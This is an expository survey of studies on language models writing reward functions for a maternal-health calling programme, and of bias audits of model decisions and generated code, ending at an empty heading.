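The best-documented case comes from ARMMAN, a non-profit in India that sends automated voice messages with health advice to pregnant women and new mothers. About 90% of them live below the World Bank's poverty line, and roughly 22% drop out within three months. Health workers phone women to encourage them to keep listening, but can reach only a small fraction each week. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes SAHELI, a system that began choosing whom to call in April 2022 and has benefited more than 350,000 mothers. People wrote SAHELI's reward, and the studies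 described here tested model-written rewards only in simulation, using ARMMAN's data.

### How a reward decides who gets a call

SAHELI treats the problem as a *restless bandit*, a model for allocating a few resources each round among many people whose condition changes whether or not they receive help. Each week a mother is either engaged (state 1), meaning she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, or not engaged (state 0). The system estimates her chance of being engaged the following week, with and without a call. The default reward is $R(s) = s$, which gives one point for each week a mother is engaged, whoever she is.

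Working out the best schedule for thousands of people would take too much computation, so SAHELI uses a shortcut called the Whittle index. Suppose the planner earned a bonus for every week it didn't call a mother. Her index is the bonus at which calling her and not calling her are worth the same. The mothers with the highest indexes get that week's calls.

If only the next week counted, a mother's index would be how much a call raises her chance of being engaged, multiplied by the reward for her engagement. Suppose a call raises Asha's chance from 20% to 50% and Meena's from 60% to 80%. Under the default reward of 1, their indexes are 0.3 and 0.2, so Asha gets the call. If a new reward gives double weight to Meena's age group, Meena's index rises to 0.4 and she gets the call instead.

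The same scaling holds over longer periods. Multiplying a mother's reward by 2 doubles her index, so the programme will call her unless a call to someone else would do more than twice as much good. The weights therefore set how much a benefit to one person counts against a benefit to another. A bonus she earns whether or not she is engaged doesn't affect her index, because a call doesn't change the bonus.

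Choosing well whom to help makes a large difference. In a seven-week trial with 23,003 mothers, using a restless bandit to choose whom to call reduced the loss of engagement by 32%, while calling mothers in turn reduced it by only 5%, which could easily be chance.

### Letting the model write and choose the reward

With the default reward, ARMMAN cannot favour a particular group, such as mothers with little education. *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that takes such requests in words. Google's Gemini Pro reads the request and a list of features, including age, income and education, and writes candidate rewards. A simulator trains a calling policy on each one and reports what share of the engaged weeks went to each group. Gemini then picks the candidate that best fits the request, and the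 next round builds on it. Eureka instead uses a fixed outside score to pick the winner, rather than the model that wrote the rewards.

The team tested 16 requests, each with a human-written benchmark reward, on simulated groups of 48 mothers. On a scale where calling mothers at random scores 0 and training on the benchmark reward scores 1, DLM averaged about 0.93 and the default reward 0.57.

Every request asked the system to keep prioritizing everyone but "slightly" favour some group, which leaves the exchange rate open. These are the rewards printed for favouring the oldest mothers:

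| Reward | Formula | Weight on the oldest, relative to others |
|---|---|---|
| Human benchmark | 0.1*s* + 2*s* × oldest | 21 |
| DLM, first attempt | 0.6*s* + 0.4*s* × oldest | 1.7 |
| DLM, after feedback | *s* + 0.2*s* × oldest | 1.2 |

Gemini's weights are closer to the ordinary meaning of "slightly" than the human ones. But when Gemini was asked to favour the youngest and oldest mothers slightly, it wrote a final reward that gave the youngest 141 times the weight of mothers in between. Gemini's rewards sometimes contain the benchmark's own numbers, 0.1 and 2, but it may have copied them from a worked example in the prompt.

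A high score doesn't show that a reward favours the right people. When asked to favour women who don't own their phone, Gemini produced final rewards that included on average only 17% of the features in the benchmark but scored 0.97. For a similar request, Behari and colleagues suggest that the model may find substitute features that correlate with the intended ones. If so, the rewards could also favour people nobody meant to include.

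A later study shows what such substitutes can look like. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, fine-tuned a small language model to write these rewards. GPT-4o mini supplied the training examples and judged which of two rewards was better, so no person's preferences went in directly. Asked to favour young and elderly mothers, two versions of the model gave a bonus of 3 for age and an unrequested bonus of 2 for low education. One also gave a bonus of 1 for low income. The researchers explain that low education or income can be an indirect sign of youth. But the bonus would also go to a middle-aged woman with little schooling, giving her three times the weight of a better-educated woman of the same age. (As printed, the bonuses don't depend on whether a mother is engaged, so they wouldn't change who gets called at all. The printed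 formulas are probably shorthand.)

### Who lost out when the model chose

In *Balancing Act*, Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) tested a modified DLM on requests to favour two groups at once, such as older mothers and mothers with little education. They plotted each candidate reward by how much it helped each group. A candidate is on the *Pareto front* if no other candidate helps one group more without helping the other less. Choosing among the candidates on the front means choosing between the groups, but choosing one off the front is a mistake, because some other candidate helps one group more and the other at least as much.

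The rewards DLM chose came from very different parts of the front, and some clearly favoured one of the two groups in the request over the other. In many other cases, DLM chose a reward that was off the front. Some of these rewards harmed one group while strongly benefiting the other.

Requests about a single group had side effects too. When the prompt was "Prioritize agents with low income", low-income mothers benefited more than under the default reward, but highly educated mothers, whom the prompt didn't mention, benefited less. Verma and colleagues attribute this to correlations between income and education.

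The number of calls is fixed, so any reward that sends more to one group sends fewer to another, whoever writes it. This result therefore doesn't show that Gemini undervalues educated women. The simulator probably contributed as well. ARMMAN had made too few calls to estimate reliably how much a call helps each mother, so the team generated those effects from a formula. In all three datasets, the formula makes calls more effective for educated mothers and less effective for those with higher incomes. The default reward thus tends to send calls to educated mothers, who then have more calls to lose when the priorities change.

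The prompt may have made the losses larger. Its worked example, for favouring older and richer mothers, rewards engagement only among women in both the oldest and the richest bracket and gives everyone else a weight of zero. If a model copies this form, mothers outside the favoured group will be called only when calls are left over. Behari and colleagues' example, by contrast, kept a weight of 0.1 for everyone.

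An auditor should also check that the code refers to the right people. *Balancing Act* prints an example in which Gemini, asked to focus on young mothers, rewards engagement among women with feature 7. In the list Gemini was given, feature 7 means having completed grades 6 to 9. If the code ran as printed, it rewarded engagement based on schooling instead of age. The printed example may combine two versions of the prompt, since feature 7 is the 10–20 age group in Behari and colleagues' longer list.

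### Taking the choice away from the model

Verma and colleagues' alternative, the Social Choice Language Model (SCLM), still uses Gemini to write rewards, but a component outside Gemini makes the final choice. It is named after social choice, the study of how to combine conflicting preferences into one decision.

1. A *generator* works like DLM. Gemini writes four rewards in each of five rounds, and all 20 go into a pool.
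2. A *scorer* rates every reward in the pool separately on each part of the request. For "favour older mothers and low-income mothers", each reward gets one score for older mothers and another for low-income mothers.
3. A *social welfare function*, which the user picks, combines the scores and selects the winner.

The main version of the scorer uses simulation. DLM writes a separate reward for each part of the request. The scorer then simulates the calls that a candidate would lead to, adds up the points they earn under each reward, and calculates the percentage change from the default policy. A version that needs less computation uses Gemini to rate the match from 1 to 5.

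The user can choose from three welfare functions. The *utilitarian* rule picks the reward with the highest sum of scores, the *Nash* rule picks the one with the highest product, and the *egalitarian* rule picks the one whose lowest score is highest. Suppose one reward improves the two groups' outcomes by 40% and 2%, and another improves them by 18% and 16%.

| Rule | Scores (40, 2) | Scores (18, 16) | Winner |
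|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (sum) | 42 | 34 | (40, 2) |
| Nash (product) | 80 | 288 | (18, 16) |
| Egalitarian (minimum) | 2 | 16 | (18, 16) |

All three belong to one family. For $n$ scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the generalized mean is

$$f_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Setting $p = 1$ gives the utilitarian rule. As $p$ approaches 0, the formula ranks rewards by the product of their scores, and as $p$ approaches minus infinity, only the lowest score counts. In the example, the winner changes at about $p = 0.66$. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, warn that small changes in $p$ can lead to very different policies. In a health-call example, they found three policies such that, for every $p$ up to 1, at least one achieves 60% or more of the best possible welfare. Staff could therefore compare the outcomes of three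 policies instead of choosing $p$.

### Asking for no side effects

The simulations covered 2,100 mothers, with 210 calls a week for 12 weeks. The mothers' features and their behaviour without calls came from ARMMAN's records, while the effects of calls were synthetic. Verma and colleagues ran 18 requests, six for one group and 12 for two groups, on 15 simulated populations.

They then tried to prevent side effects on features that a request didn't mention. For DLM, they added this goal to the prompt. For SCLM, they added a score for each unmentioned feature, based on how far the pattern of benefits moved from the default. They measured this with the *earth mover's distance*, which accounts for how much benefit shifted between brackets and how far, so a larger distance means a bigger side effect.

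| System | Summed gain for the requested groups | Unintended shift |
|---|---|---|
| DLM, request only | 6.8% | 0.302 |
| DLM, told to avoid shifts | −0.3% | 0.276 |
| SCLM, request only | 13.1% | 0.316 |
| SCLM, with scores for shifts | 15.4% | 0.099 |

Adding words to DLM's prompt eliminated the gain for the requested groups and barely changed the shift, which fell from 0.302 to 0.276, a difference about the size of the random error. SCLM cut the shift by about two-thirds and still helped the requested groups.

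Part of SCLM's advantage on shifts comes from selecting on the same kind of measure that the table reports. DLM's standard selection prompt also lists the benefits under each candidate but not under the default reward. If the extended prompt kept this format, Gemini had no baseline for judging a shift. Gemini Pro is several generations old, and a 2026 model might follow the same instruction much better. The result is still a good reason to measure whether an added clause works before relying on it.

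In the table, adding shifts to the scoring raised SCLM's gain for the requested groups from 13.1% to 15.4%. This is odd because an extra goal could not have raised the gain if both versions had chosen from the same pool and the scorer had measured gains as the evaluation did. Either the pools differed or the scorer measured gains differently from the evaluation.

A similar test measured the total benefit to all mothers. Favouring particular groups with DLM lowered the total by 6.2% compared with the default reward. Asking DLM in words to maximize the total reduced this loss only to 5.7% and halved the requested groups' gain, from 6.8% to 3.4%. When SCLM also scored the total, its loss fell from 5.4% to 3.9% and the groups' gain fell from 13.1% to 8.9%. Favouring a group still lowered the total under both systems, but SCLM's user could see the loss and decide whether to accept it.

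### How much can a bad score hurt?

The scorer's estimates contain errors, but Verma and colleagues prove a limit on how much these errors can reduce welfare. If every estimated score lies between $\alpha$ and $1/\alpha$ times the true score, the selected reward's welfare falls short of the best available by at most a fraction $1 - \alpha^2$.

With $\alpha = 0.9$, the limit is 19%. The scorer might underestimate the best reward's true welfare of 100 as 90 and overestimate another reward's true welfare of 81 as 90. Because their scores are equal, the selector could pick the second reward and lose 19. A reward with a true welfare below 81 would score lower than the best reward, so the selector wouldn't pick it.

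The guarantee weakens quickly when gains are small. If the true gain is 2% and the scorer estimates 1%, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the limit rises to 75%. The guarantee also covers only the 20 rewards in the pool and applies to each score as defined, so a scorer that measures the wrong group very accurately can satisfy the bound and still select a reward that nobody wanted.

### Value choices that remain

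*The scorer* reintroduces some of the model's choices, because DLM writes the separate rewards that define success for each part of a request. Gemini therefore still determines who counts as "low income" and how much extra weight they get. The evaluation also depends on a choice, since it counts only the lowest or highest bracket. The next table shows the summed gains from the 12 two-group requests when "low" and "high" cover more brackets.

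| Selector | One bracket | Two brackets | Three brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLM | 6.2% | −0.5% | −8.7% |
| SCLM, utilitarian | 21.5% | 10.6% | −3.4% |
| SCLM, egalitarian | 11.5% | 7.9% | −0.4% |

Verma and colleagues describe the trends as very similar, and SCLM beats DLM throughout. But if "low income" means the lowest three of the seven brackets, the groups named in the request did worse on average than they would have without it. The rewards probably helped the most extreme bracket partly by shifting help away from the brackets next to it.

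The egalitarian rule also failed to protect the less-favoured group under the narrow definition. That group gained 2.1% under the egalitarian rule and 2.2% under the utilitarian rule, and the utilitarian rule's summed gain was nearly twice as large. Under wider definitions, the egalitarian rule protected that group better. Using Gemini's 1-to-5 ratings as scores gave weaker results. Verma and colleagues write that the ratings version still beat every baseline, but with the Nash rule its summed gain was −0.7%, well below DLM's.

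The effect of a welfare function depends on the scale of the scores as well as the rule. Scoring by percentage gain gives a small group as much influence as a large one. In one printed simulation, mothers aged 51 to 60 accounted for about 12 points of benefit and those aged 21 to 30 for about 469. A 40% gain for the older group would add about 5 points, while a 2% gain for the younger group would add about 9. A utilitarian rule applied to percentages would rank the older group's gain higher, although it does less good in total. Using totals doesn't always remove the problem. Killian, Jain and colleagues (2023) show in *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* that maximizing the product of group totals heavily favours small groups, which they had to correct for.

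The scores for side effects use yet another scale. SCLM rescales them so that the worst reward in the pool gets 0 and the best gets 1, while a 15% gain for a requested group counts as 0.15. If the utilitarian rule adds these numbers directly, going from the worst to the best reward on one side effect counts as much as doubling a requested group's benefit. The side-effect scores also depend on which other rewards are in the pool. Two rewards with shifts of 0.1 and 0.3 score 1 and 0 if they are the only candidates, but adding a third with a shift of 0.9 raises the second one's score to 0.75. A candidate that nobody would choose can therefore change which of the others scores highest overall. These tradeoffs come from the arithmetic, so a different language model wouldn't remove them.

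*The default baseline* causes a problem for the Nash rule, which needs positive scores, because a percentage change from the default can be negative. Applied directly to percentage changes, the rule would prefer a reward that left both groups 20% worse off (−20 × −20 = 400) to either reward in the earlier example. One fix is to express each outcome as a multiple of the default, so that gains of 40% and 2% become 1.40 and 1.02. But the Nash rule then picks the unequal reward (1.40 × 1.02 = 1.43) over the more equal one (1.18 × 1.16 = 1.37). Verma and colleagues found that the Nash and utilitarian rules gave very similar results with the simulation scorer. This would be expected if their code made a correction like this one, because for small gains the product then ranks rewards almost as the sum does.

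The baseline also determines which pattern of benefits counts as having no side effects. The default reward treats every engaged week equally, so it sends calls to the people they help most. Killian and colleagues illustrate the problem with a diabetes programme that lends out blood-sugar monitors. Patients comfortable with technology improve quickly, so they get the monitors, and patients who would improve more slowly may never get one. Penalizing any shift from the default would help preserve that gap. The penalty is also the same whether benefits move towards the worse-off group or away from it.

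Leaving the choice of welfare function to a language model wouldn't be neutral either. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) put models in charge of distributing resources in a simulation and found that most favoured efficiency, even when this led to severe inequality. Prompts that used threats or temptations could push them towards fairer outcomes. Like audits of how models allocate kidneys, this is only indirect evidence of what they would write into a reward.

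## Bias audits: whose interests the model discounts

Unlike the requests to the health-call system, which named the groups to favour, most prompts for reward functions name no group, so reading the prompt won't reveal whether the model discounts someone's interests. Researchers have looked for this kind of bias mostly in decisions, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and sometimes in code.

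### One scene, many pedestrians

A *paired-prompt test* changes one detail of a prompt, keeps the rest the same and compares the model's outputs. Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe one for driving, called FairYield, in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*. They picked photographs in which a single pedestrian near the car was about to cross, and had a vision-language model describe each scene in up to five sentences. They deleted any mention of gender, dropped descriptions that implied the car had to stop, and kept 3,157 scenes. Then they added the pedestrian's gender, ethnicity, religion, disability, age, skin tone or wealth, and asked four language models whether to stop.

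Qwen-3 stopped for 61% of pedestrians described as female, and for 92% when the text gave no gender. It stopped for only 10% of those described as paralysed. The other models usually stopped for everyone. Llama-3.1 stopped at least 99.6% of the time for every disability label except "paralysed", for which it stopped 95% of the time. Most of GPT-4o's differences were not statistically significant. It stopped slightly less often for Muslim, Christian and Sikh pedestrians than for Jewish ones, but a gap of half a percentage point is only about 16 scenes.

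The gap between 61% and 92% reflects two changes, because the longer prompt adds a description and makes the pedestrian female. Comparing women with men is cleaner, and Qwen-3 stopped significantly less often for women in that comparison too. The result for paralysed pedestrians is harder to interpret because a paralysed person walking towards the kerb is close to a contradiction, so the model may have inferred that nobody was about to cross. That would still be dangerous on a road, but it isn't the same as discounting the person's interests.

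Stop rates also don't show how strongly a label affects a model, because Yoldas and colleagues recorded only the more probable answer. If a label lowered the probability of "yes" from 51% to 49% in every scene, the stop rate would fall from 100% to zero. If it lowered the probability from 99% to 60%, the stop rate would stay at 100%.

### When the model supplies the label

Two photographs that differ only in who is crossing are hard to find, so Yoldas and colleagues used a *self-consistency test* for vision-language models. They asked each model whether the pedestrian meant to cross and whether the car had to stop for the crossing to be safe. If the model answered yes to both, they asked separately whether the car should stop and what the pedestrian's gender, ethnicity and other characteristics probably were. A consistent model would always answer that the car should stop in these scenes,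 whatever it guessed about the person.

None of the models came close. Their median stop rates ran from 1% to 30%, so the test mostly found inconsistencies within models. Qwen-3-VL stopped for 35% of pedestrians it labelled female and 28% of those it labelled male, while Qwen-3 with text stopped more often for male pedestrians. Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7% of people it labelled "fair white" and none it labelled "dark".

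The test doesn't require knowing anyone's true identity, but it can only show an association. A dim photograph, for example, might lead a model both to guess that the pedestrian has dark skin and to miss the reason the car should stop. Yoldas and colleagues acknowledge that scene context may affect the results. They couldn't run the test on GPT-4o because it refused to guess personal characteristics.

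All the models in both tests except GPT-4o were small, with between 7 and 13 billion parameters. The models judged still scenes one at a time, and none wrote or scored a reward.

In an earlier audit, *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, both now long out of date, unfinished sentences about trust, security risk and rescue priority. GPT-3.5 assigned low trust to blind and paralysed people, and Mistral rated Palestinian and Muslim people as high security risks. Both models tended to give low rescue priority to socially dominant groups, such as white and able-bodied people. In a prompt about office cleaning, the word "gypsy" made a dirty room likely but "Romani" did not, although both words refer to the same people. An audit that uses one word per group could therefore measure a reaction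 to the word rather than to the group.

### Choosing between patients

Choices between two people come closer to revealing how much weight a model gives each attribute, because they set one attribute against another. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked language models to make the same choices that earlier studies had given people, each about which of two patients should get a single kidney.

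When the patients differed only in age or drinking, the models mostly agreed with people and chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker. They agreed less about dependents. Most people favoured the patient with more dependents, but Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models agreed with people when only the number of dependents differed, but not when age or drinking differed too.

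A larger comparison used eight patient profiles, combining two ages, two drinking habits and two states of health. The 289 human respondents generally put age ahead of drinking, but they made exceptions, such as choosing an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer. Many models put drinking ahead of age. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker, while the DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient.

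A reward function can let one attribute override all the others without looking unusual. If three yes-or-no attributes have weights of 4, 2 and 1, the attribute with a weight of 4 always decides, because the others add up to only 3. With weights of 3, 2 and 2, the two smaller ones together can outweigh the largest. An auditor should therefore compare the largest weight with the sum of the rest.

In transplant cases designed to divide opinion, models put more weight than people do on the years of life the transplant would add and the hours the patient would work afterwards, and less on time spent waiting and obesity.

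The models' responses also varied much less than people's. About 17% of human responses went against the majority choice, compared with 0.2% to 6% of responses from each model. When Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin, people used it regularly but models rarely did, even after four rewordings.

Fine-tuning helped the models match people's choices more than it helped them match when people flipped a coin. The team trained four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, then tested them on new decisions by the same people. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, rose from 58% to 77% accuracy. A simple decision tree trained on the same data reached 78% and has rules anyone can read. The fine-tuned models also began to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips came where people had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where people had flipped.

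### Agreeing about blame but not about treatment

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), a later study, found almost the opposite tendency in 12 newer models, tested in 19 configurations. The test cases involved two patients, only one of whom had damaged their health by drinking, smoking or taking drugs. Models and people agreed that such patients were responsible for their behaviour, with average ratings of 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5.

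People gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful habit 67.6% of the time, compared with 24.7% for models without extended reasoning and 9.4% for models with it. Most of the remaining responses left the decision to chance. The models also rated allocation by past behaviour as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 out of 7 against 3.9. As Hosseini and colleagues point out, there is no consensus that people are right here, so the difference isn't necessarily a fault in the models.

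Coin flips were rare in one study and dominant in the other. The wording of the random option doesn't explain this, because Hosseini and colleagues tried "flip a coin" and got the same result. They attribute the difference to the scenario. Their two patients had only one difference, which the models declined to act on, whereas the patients in the earlier study differed in age and health. Hosseini and colleagues also tested newer models. Either way, asking a model whether drinking makes a patient responsible wouldn't predict how much weight it puts on drinking in a reward.

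A reward also can't express "decide at random" by giving two people equal weight. In the health-call system, equal weights send the call to whoever would benefit more. A random choice would require a lottery in the rule that assigns the calls.

### Same preferences, different reward models

Some reward scorers are *reward models*, networks that start out as language models and learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranked possible answers by score. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships lower. In one pair from the same developer, trained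 on the same preferences, the top answer was "Freedom" for the Llama version and "Love" for the Gemma version.

To trace the difference, the team first looked at the language models underneath. Llama gave the achievement words relatively higher probabilities and Gemma the relationship words, even before either model had been trained to follow instructions. They then treated the gap in probabilities as a reward in its own right. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$,

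$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{Llama}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{Gemma}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that a model gives the answer, $\beta$ is a scale and $c(x)$ doesn't depend on the answer. In theory, fine-tuning Gemma on this reward would turn it into Llama. After the team adjusted the score to ignore words that neither model would use, "Freedom" beat "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models.

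Finally, they trained their own reward models on both bases with identical data and settings. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing. It took about 100,000 preference pairs or more to reduce the gap substantially, and even that didn't close it between Qwen and the other two.

This is strong evidence that the base model can affect a scorer's values. It is weaker evidence about rewards for cars or robots, because a model's preference for the word "freedom" may be unrelated to how heavily it penalizes a crash. The Gemma and Qwen scorers in the highway experiment also led to different driving, but that study had no controls that could link the difference to pretraining. A reward writer's code comes from the same kind of probabilities, but nobody appears to have tested whether this difference affects the weights in that code.

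### What happens when the model writes code

Three audits of ordinary code test something closer to reward writing. In *FairCoder* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025), models completed functions that add or subtract points for job candidates, college applicants and patients waiting for therapy. These functions resemble rewards because they give each attribute a weight. The 11 models showed little bias on gender and race, but more on age in hiring and on parents' income and education in admissions. Nine of the 11 scored worse on fairness when they wrote test cases for a function instead of the function itself.

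In *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, Chen, Tang and Storer (2026) had GPT-4o write functions that judge credit risk. They ran the functions on 1,000 people, then changed one attribute at a time. The threshold for calling a function sensitive to an attribute was a changed result for 10% of people. The table gives the share of sensitive functions.

| Attribute changed | Told to use every attribute | Free to choose |
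|---|---|---|
| Sex | 62% | 21% |
| Housing | 83% | 3% |
| Job | 90% | 15% |
| Age | 85% | 94% |

In the middle column, the prompt required sex as an input, so including it isn't a silent default, although the direction and size of its effect may be. In the last column, GPT-4o chose to use sex. The prompt therefore accounts for much of the sensitivity to sex, but not the sensitivity to age.

In *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026) had four older models each write five programs for each of 343 tasks, such as choosing suitable journalists. They ran each program on imaginary people who differed in one attribute, and flagged the program if its answer changed. The share of programs flagged ranged from 28% to 61% across the models. These totals depend heavily on which attributes count as sensitive. Claude 3 Haiku's programs used race improperly 4% of the time and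 employment status 23% of the time.

The direction of the bias is better evidence about the models, because the tasks alone can't have determined it. On identical tasks, GPT-3.5's biased programs most often favoured Black people, those of Google's codechat-bison favoured white people, and CodeLlama's favoured Asian people. Asking for fairness didn't reliably reduce the bias. When the prompt told GPT-3.5 to think step by step and ensure fairness, its failure rate rose from 61% to 73%.

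All three audits listed sensitive attributes among the available inputs. A driving simulator usually has no variable for a pedestrian's religion or gender, so a model writing a reward for it can't use either. A model that stops less often for women in an audit might therefore write a reward that treats men and women identically.

### Code that never mentions a group

Removing the variable doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Suppose a driving reward gives 1 point for letting a pedestrian cross, subtracts 0.1 for every second the car stands still, and gives 0 for driving on safely. On a road 10 metres wide, someone walking at 1.2 m/s takes 8.3 seconds to cross, and someone walking at 0.8 m/s takes 12.5. Waiting for the faster walker therefore scores about 0.17 and waiting for the slower one scores −0.25, so the reward favours stopping only for the faster walker.

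| Pedestrian | For giving way | For standing still | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m/s | +1 | −0.83 | +0.17 |
| 0.8 m/s | +1 | −1.25 | −0.25 |

The reward favours stopping for the faster walker and driving past the slower one, who is more likely to be old or disabled. The formula doesn't include age, so a test that swaps "young" for "old" in the code's inputs would show no difference. Walking speed acts as a *proxy*, or stand-in, for age.

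Leaving a term out of the reward can have a similar effect. If the reward gives nothing for letting people cross, the car never stops and pedestrians must wait for a gap in traffic. If cars pass at random, one every 10 seconds on average, the faster walker waits about 5 seconds for a long enough gap and the slower one waits about 12.

### A paired-prompt audit for reward writers

No one appears to have published a paired-prompt test of a language model that writes reward functions. The studies above suggest that an auditor could give the model several versions of a prompt asking for a reward function for driving through a town with pedestrian crossings, then compare the results.

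| Version | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, sampled in two separate batches | How much drafts vary by chance |
| "Most pedestrians here live nearby" | The effect of adding any sentence |
| "Most pedestrians here are Christian" or "Muslim" | Whether an irrelevant group label changes the reward |
| "Most pedestrians here are elderly" | Whether a label that may matter changes it |
| "Most pedestrians here take 13 seconds to cross" | Whether the audit can detect a justified change |

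An audit needs repeated samples of the original prompt, because drafts differ even when the wording doesn't. *Code Roulette* (2025) uses such samples as the baseline for measuring how much rewording changes generated code. The crossing-time version also helps interpret the elderly one. If the two lead to similar rewards, the model may have inferred only that older people walk slowly. If the word "elderly" leads to a lower penalty for making people wait, walking speed doesn't explain the difference.

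Each version should use several words for each group. The auditor should also repeat the test with age and gender among the simulator's variables, to see whether the model uses them when they are available. The auditor should keep sampling settings fixed throughout. Rabbi and colleagues found that lowering CodeLlama's temperature from 1.0 to 0.2, which makes its output less random, raised its failure rate from 28% to 65%.

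*The number of drafts* depends on the smallest difference worth finding. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% in the share of drafts with a given term, an auditor needs about 90 drafts per version. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% takes nearly 400. Detecting a shift of half a standard deviation in a weight takes about 63. Ten drafts of a single prompt would reveal only a difference of roughly 60 percentage points or more. All of these should be first drafts.

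The auditor should also choose the main comparisons in advance. FairYield has 14 versions of each scene for disability alone, which makes 91 possible pairs. Even if a model treated all the versions alike, four or five pairs on average would show a significant difference at the usual 5% level by chance.

In the code, the auditor should compare which terms appear and how they are weighted against each other, such as how many seconds of delay to the car count the same as one second of waiting for a pedestrian. Running every draft on the same recorded drives while changing one pedestrian trait at a time, including walking speed, height and anything else that could serve as a proxy, would also catch differences in the shape of the formula. For a reward scorer, the equivalent test is to compare average scores across groups for equally good outcomes. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for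 All* (2025) defines a reward model as fair if those averages match within a set tolerance.

The auditor should compare stop rates, waiting times and near misses in the trained behaviour for each kind of pedestrian, including groups that neither the prompt nor the code mentions. The policies should come from randomly chosen drafts, and all of them should face the same pedestrians in the same simulator.

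A small pilot can show how to divide training runs between rewards and seeds. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* crossed five generated rewards with five training seeds to separate the two sources of variation. On one grid-world task, success rates had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points between rewards and only 0.3 between seeds. In a case like that, 60 runs give an average with a standard error of about 6 points if each run uses a different reward, but about 14 points if they are split into five runs on each of 12 rewards. On the paper's robot-control tasks, differences between rewards accounted for a smaller share of the variation, so an audit there would need several seeds per reward.

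If slow walkers wait longer under every version of the prompt, including the original, the group labels didn't cause the difference. The model may have penalized standing still too heavily, or the simulator may have had no variable for a pedestrian's waiting time. Adding the missing variable and comparing human-written rewards, the usual checks for a silent default, would help separate these explanations.

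## Asking people which tradeoff they want

Once an audit has found a silent default, someone has to decide what should replace it. Showing people the weights and letting them change the ones they disagree with rarely works, even with experts.

### Why weights are hard to judge

Under the generated highway reward, driving at 25 m/s instead of 20 is worth a crash risk of up to 39%, even though the reward's weight of 0.6 on avoiding crashes looks cautious. Hardly anyone would agree to that if they saw it as a choice between two drives. The risk can't be worked out from the weights alone, and the other details that affect it are often hard to find. Knox and colleagues found that only one of the ten driving papers they studied closely thoroughly described its reward function, discount, ending conditions and time step.

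In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), Muslimani, Du and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to set the eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. The weights were meant to match the preferences of an expert, who had picked the better clip in each of 15 pairs. Five of them could see the total reward their weights gave each clip. These five adjusted their weights 50 times on average, but landers trained on their final rewards reached the pad in 20% of attempts. The standard error was also 20 points, which is possible only if one person's reward nearly always worked and the other four almost never did.

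The other six practitioners also saw a score for how well their weights agreed with the expert's choices. Their landers succeeded 63% of the time, though the practitioners still made 44 adjustments on average. The groups were tiny, but all the practitioners had advanced degrees, so most passengers or patients would presumably find the task harder.

Comparing outcomes can also work better than describing the tradeoff in words. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this with Gemini 3 standing in for a person. In one task, the target reward for giving insulin put health risks first. When Gemini wrote a reward from a very detailed description of that target, the reward's rankings correlated with the target's at only 0.21. When Gemini used the same description to choose between pairs of imagined outcomes, weights fitted to its choices reached 0.84. The second method also built its reward terms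 differently, which may explain some of the gain. In a traffic task that balanced speed against safe distances, comparisons scored 0.20, which was not clearly better than the 0.17 from a written description.

### Three hard brakes or two more minutes

Suppose a passenger can choose between an 18-minute trip with three hard brakes and a 20-minute trip with none. The reward subtracts $w_t$ for each minute and $w_b$ for each hard brake. If the passenger chooses the smooth trip, then

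$$20\,w_t < 18\,w_t + 3\,w_b \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{w_b}{w_t} > \frac{2}{3}$$

To this passenger, avoiding one hard brake is worth more than 40 seconds. The answer rules out every pair of weights with a lower ratio, including any generated reward that prices a hard brake at, say, 5 seconds. Choosing the fast trip would have ruled out the higher ratios instead. More questions narrow the range:

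| Time saved by the trip with three hard brakes | Choice | Price of one hard brake |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | smooth trip | over 40 seconds |
| 6 minutes | fast trip | 40 to 120 seconds |
| 4 minutes | smooth trip | 80 to 120 seconds |
| 5 minutes | fast trip | 80 to 100 seconds |

The same method works with more than two reward terms. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) gives the general rule. Let $\psi$ be the list of differences between two trips, such as 2 fewer minutes and 3 more brakes. The person's choice shows whether the weighted sum $w^\top\psi$ is positive or negative, so each answer rules out the weights on one side of a boundary.

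The question has to mention everything that differs between the trips. A passenger who takes hard braking as a sign of a near miss will answer about crash risk as well as comfort, so the question should specify that the risk is the same. The calculation also assumes that the third hard brake is as unpleasant as the first. Asking about trips with one hard brake and with six would test that.

### From objectives to weights

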